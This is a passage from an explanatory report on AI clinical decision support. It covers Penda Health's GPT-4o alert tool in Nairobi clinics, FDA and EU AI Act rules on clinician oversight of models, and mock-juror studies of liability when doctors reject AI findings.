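Hiding a score reduces what the clinician has to read, but the clinician must then work out more alone. Clinicians in the study rated the patients as slightly harder when the model deferred.

### Interrupting only on disagreement

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool that takes the opposite approach and stays in the background until it finds a problem. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time they finish an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, describes the three possible responses:

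- **Green:** no concerns. A tick appears.
- **Yellow:** moderate concerns. A bell appears, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a possible danger to the patient. A pop-up gives the reason and suggests an action, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

After a red alert, the officer can change the decision or leave it as it is. They always commit to a view first, because the model can only review what they have written.

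Penda found it hard to time the check. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Officers had to open an earlier version themselves, and did so in only about 60% of visits.

In a study of nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. It also ran the tool invisibly for the other half, to record which alerts they would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then sped up the tool, coached the officers, and told each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

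Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The first two columns of figures below are derived from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report for the period after coaching began. The other columns show how often the physicians found an error for each final colour.

| Error in | Without tool | With tool | Ended green | Ended yellow | Ended red |
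|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 31% | 33% | 29% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 21% | 35% | 46% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 34% | 54% | 68% |

The colours were a useful guide to errors, except for tests. But a third of the visits that ended green on treatment contained a treatment error. Jongsma and Sand raised a similar objection to calling a second physician only when the AI disagrees with the first, because nobody then examines the cases where the first physician and the AI agree but are both wrong.

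The physicians saw only the written record, and the tool encouraged officers to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Korom and colleagues describe another infant, with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. The infant died, and it is unclear whether the infant's clinical officer saw the alerts.

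A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better when their clinical officer had the tool. It followed 9,347 patients of 103 officers for 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

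The trial therefore did not show a benefit to patients. It could have detected a halving of failures, but not a modest improvement on a rate that was already low. However, expert reviewers rated diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate when the officers had the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they fully followed at most 195 of the 918 sound alerts (21%). The experts judged the officer's response to be justified in 284 cases. A newer model would probably produce fewer bad alerts, but the larger problem here was that officers did not fully act on good ones.

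Neither study shows that the tool helps officers tell sound advice from bad. Penda's coaching led them to agree with the model more, which probably reduced errors because the alerts were mostly sound. The 42 doubtful alerts are too few to show much about how well officers resist bad advice.

The effect on time is also uncertain. In the first study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference was largest in visits with many alerts. In the trial, which did not add incentives to use the tool, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups. Officers may have saved time partly by not acting on the alerts.

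Penda's measure of success could also discourage officers from overriding bad red alerts, because it counts every overridden red alert against them, whether or not the alert was right. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Penda could have experts review a sample of the overridden alerts and coach only the officers who were wrong.

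## What do regulators and juries expect of a clinician who disagrees with a model?

Regulators and courts, like Penda's managers, can affect how willing clinicians are to override a model. Regulators decide what developers must tell clinicians about a prediction, and a jury may later decide whether a clinician was careless to reject it. American and European regulators want clinicians to use their own judgement. But experiments with mock jurors suggest that jurors will be less sympathetic to a clinician who rejects a correct AI finding than to one who had no AI.

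### When American law leaves the checking to the clinician

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions if its intended purpose meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
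2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

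The first condition rules out any model that reads X-rays, brain scans, skin photographs or tissue slides, however good its explanations are. The fourth makes a kind of explanation part of the law, but it concerns the software's purpose, so a developer does not have to prove that clinicians actually judge for themselves.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of these conditions. The agency revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that it keeps many existing policies.

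To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers tell the clinician, in plain language:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, with enough detail about the data and results for the clinician to judge whether it suits their own patients
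- what is known and unknown about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values

These recommendations are not binding, and developers may find other ways to make independent review possible. Most of the list concerns the model as a whole, but one of the FDA's examples shows that the agency also expects some explanation of the individual recommendation. In that example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision isn't urgent. It still fails the fourth condition, partly because the clinician can't see all the inputs or find out whether the training and test data were independent. It also gives no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

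A feature attribution could supply those key variables. The guidance doesn't include a test of whether the attribution is faithful to the model, so a SHAP chart that changed from one run to the next might be acceptable.

The FDA says that automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the system did not prompt them (errors of omission). It argues that urgency makes the bias worse because the user has no time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore cannot meet the fourth condition. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that urgency no longer counts under the third condition but still counts under the fourth.

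The FDA treats two versions of one program differently. The first predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It strictly fails the third condition because it gives one specific output instead of a list of options. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The second version predicts an event within the next 24 hours, and the FDA regulates it as a device.

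The devices the FDA lists also include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. The model that gave the sepsis patient a 30% risk would almost certainly be a device too, whatever explanation came with it. This seems sensible, since a clinician whose patient is getting worse may not have time to repeat a lactate test or find out who ordered a blood culture. An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues gives some support to the FDA's view of urgency. Pathologists relied more on the AI when they had only ten seconds, though they didn't abandon correct judgements more often.

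### What the European Union will require

The European Union's AI Act has no similar exemption for software that a clinician can check. Instead, it requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most medical devices that use AI, to design them so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

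- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what can help people interpret an output, so it does not clearly require a heat map or a SHAP chart for each prediction.

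Hospitals have duties too. Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* quotes Article 26, which requires organisations using high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that lets its doctors override a model but gives them no time to check its predictions arguably fails to provide that support.

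Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

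Few patients are likely to benefit, because the right applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Most medical devices are high-risk under Annex I instead, so a patient could use Article 86 only if the device's use also appeared in Annex III. Even then, a hospital could probably comply by explaining that the doctor had considered the model's 30% estimate along with the examination and the blood results, without showing how the model reached 30%.

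The oversight duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original Act would have applied in full by 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the timetable. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for most medical devices that use AI, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

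The duties could still change before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the Act. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026. The decision disappointed the industry association MedTech Europe (2026), which wanted to handle AI through existing device law. But the amendment lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the Act where device law already gives equivalent protection.

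The same amendment weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support that knowledge.

### What the rules assume about explanations

Each requirement relies on an assumption about what clinicians or patients will do with the information they get.

| Requirement | Assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
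| Show the basis of a recommendation (US) | Clinicians who can review the basis will notice when it is bad | Heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from biased models |
| Keep users aware of automation bias (EU) | Awareness makes people check more carefully | It may only make them reject more advice, right or wrong |
| Help users interpret the output (EU) | Interpretation tools describe the model correctly | Different methods, or two runs of one method, can give different reasons |
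| Let users override the output (EU) | Users can tell when they should | Clinicians often reject right predictions and accept wrong ones |
| Explain the decision to the person affected (EU) | People can judge a decision once someone explains it | Written rationales made lay people more likely to accept wrong skin diagnoses |

The FDA's recommendations are better than the first row suggests because they cover more than the model's reasoning. A warning about an unexpected value could lead the sepsis patient's clinician to the faulty lactate sample, even if the screen showed no feature attribution. A description of the training data could show that the data included few patients like this one.

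Explaining a recommendation does little to prevent errors of omission. In the eye-tracking study, for example, readers overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked. They might have searched more carefully if they had known how often the model misses cancers.

American and European regulators also single out overreliance. Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 mentions the opposite error of rejecting good advice, which did more damage in Gaube and colleagues' experiment with brain scans. A product could therefore satisfy both even if clinicians ignored most of its correct predictions.

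### Mock jurors and the rejected finding

Regulators can protect a clinician's freedom to disagree with a model, but jurors may still hold the disagreement against them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality in a patient who later died.

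The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story. The table gives results for four of those versions in the brain case.

| What participants read | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| The AI also found no bleed, with its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

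In the November Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports a similar pattern for the chest case, a missed lung cancer. When the AI had found the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff, a higher share than when the AI, like the radiologist, had missed it.

In the brain case, the share of people who sided with the plaintiff rose by about 17 percentage points when the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding. It fell by only about six points when the AI agreed with the radiologist, and with roughly 260 people per version, that drop could be due to chance.

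Jurors have some reason to be harsher when the AI found the bleed, because the radiologist dismissed a warning. But how seriously a radiologist should take such a warning depends on how often the AI's warnings are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags 45 of those and 95 of the others. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are right. A radiologist who looks carefully and rejects a flag will usually be correct, but the jury hears only about the case where the flag was right.

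Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient. In the version with the error rate in the table, participants were told the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Bettelheim reports that information about errors also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

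That explanation works when the radiologist rejected the AI's flag. It works less well when both missed the bleed, because agreeing with a fallible AI should be a weaker excuse. Perhaps participants concluded that some bleeds are hard to see.

### Reading the scan twice

In a companion experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the team tested whether the radiologist's workflow made a difference. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about the brain bleed. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly decided that it showed no bleed. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

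Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who looked twice. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the radiologist who looked twice both formed an independent opinion and did more work, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

The result gives hospitals a legal reason to have clinicians record a judgement before they see the model's output. It doesn't show that reading twice helps the patient, because the patient suffered the same harm in both versions.

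### When the model recommends a treatment

Other experiments concern treatment decisions instead of a missed diagnosis. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a scenario in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient was then harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

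The patient in the story has ovarian cancer, and the AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. In each pair of rows in this table, the doctor gives the same treatment.

| Dose given | Doctor's response to the AI | American public | German public | German physicians |
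|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted its advice | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard | Rejected its advice | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted its advice | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected its advice | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

In every pair, the doctor who had gone against the AI got a lower rating than the one who had followed it, though both gave the same treatment. The difference was statistically significant for both doses among the American public, only for the standard dose among the German public, and only for the nonstandard dose among German physicians.

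Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that fear of liability need not stop doctors from using AI, because following its unusual advice was not rated less reasonable than rejecting it. The same ratings suggest that a doctor who gives standard treatment against the AI's advice loses some of the protection that standard treatment usually provides. The differences were small, though, and even the lowest average rating was above the midpoint of the scale.

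### Mock verdicts are not case law

Participants in these experiments read a short description of a case, whereas a real American jury hears competing experts and discusses the evidence. A plaintiff must also prove that the doctor's failure caused the harm, but participants in the chemotherapy experiment were told to assume it did. A defence expert could explain how often the AI raises false alarms, and the experiments suggest this would help the doctor.

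Experts told Axios that there are few precedents for how AI affects malpractice liability in a field like radiology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, calls the law ambiguous and notes that traditional doctrine holds the clinician liable. Precedents may take years to develop because most malpractice cases settle out of court and trials are slow.

Lawsuits over earlier imaging technologies also took years to appear. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports figures that Leonard Berlin collected on lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois. The first ultrasound lawsuit came more than ten years after the technology was introduced, the first CT lawsuit after eight years and the first MRI lawsuit after four.

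Berlin also observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a radiologist who missed it. This is a form of hindsight bias. An AI's mark on the image could make this bias worse, because the jury would know that the AI had flagged the abnormality at the time.

Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the double-reading experiment, says that mock verdicts can help people decide whether to settle a case even when there are no precedents. The verdicts can also influence clinicians who read about them.

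### How liability changes the treatment threshold

Grayson Baird, another member of the team, says the consequences of disagreeing with AI give radiologists an incentive not to, and that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up. Bernstein also worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves.

Fear of liability could change the clinician's decision about the sepsis patient. If the blood culture order only reflected the team's own suspicion, the combined risk is 12%, which is below the 15% treatment threshold, so the clinician should wait. That threshold assumes a missed case of sepsis is 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. But if the clinician expects a jury to punish them for rejecting the model's 30% estimate, a missed case becomes worse for them personally. If it seems 50% worse, it counts as 8.5 times as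 bad as an unnecessary treatment, and the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 8.5), or about 10.5%. The clinician now treats the patient, even though the patient's risk is still 12%.

An explanation can't remove this incentive. Even if it gives the clinician an excellent reason to discount the prediction, about 12 in every 100 patients like this one will still develop sepsis, and some may sue. The clinician might be more willing to wait if they expected a jury to hear the reason and take it seriously.

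### Writing down the reason

*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep a permanent record of AI findings on the images. A lawyer could therefore discover years later that a clinician had rejected one. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record would show the AI's finding and the missed diagnosis, but not why the clinician disagreed.

A note written at the time could fill this gap, especially if it gave a reason others could check. "Lactate sample processed late, repeat result 1.4" shows that the clinician investigated the prediction, whereas "Disagree with AI" shows only that they saw it. An explanation showing that lactate had raised the model's estimate more than anything else would strengthen the first note. But the explanation could also count against a clinician who ignored it, because it would prove that the raised lactate was on the screen.

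The double-reading experiment suggests that jurors give doctors credit for visible care, but it did not test the effect of a written reason. Researchers could test this by adding a written reason to the same story, giving some participants a good reason and others a vague one.

Requiring clinicians to justify every override could backfire by making it easier to accept the model's output, as in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example. A hospital could reduce this problem by asking for the same short note whenever a clinician's first judgement conflicts with the model, whether or not they then follow it.

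The hospital could also use these notes to compare clinicians' reasons with their patients' outcomes. If clinicians often rejected a high estimate because the patient looked well, and those patients developed sepsis as often as the model had predicted, the hospital could tell staff that this was a poor reason.

### What the American Medical Association wants

Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

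Some of the responsibility should arguably move from physicians to companies. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think too much responsibility falls on physicians because people assume physicians control how the technology is used.

However, a shield might do little for the radiologists in the mock trials. The AI was right and the harm came from rejecting its finding, so it would be hard to argue that the AI product had harmed the patient. Depending on how legislators wrote it, a shield could also increase the pressure to agree with AI, by protecting doctors who follow a wrong prediction but not those who reject a right one.

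The demand for performance data is more promising. Requiring companies to disclose how often their products raise false alarms and miss disease would help clinicians judge when to reject a finding and jurors judge whether rejecting it was careless.
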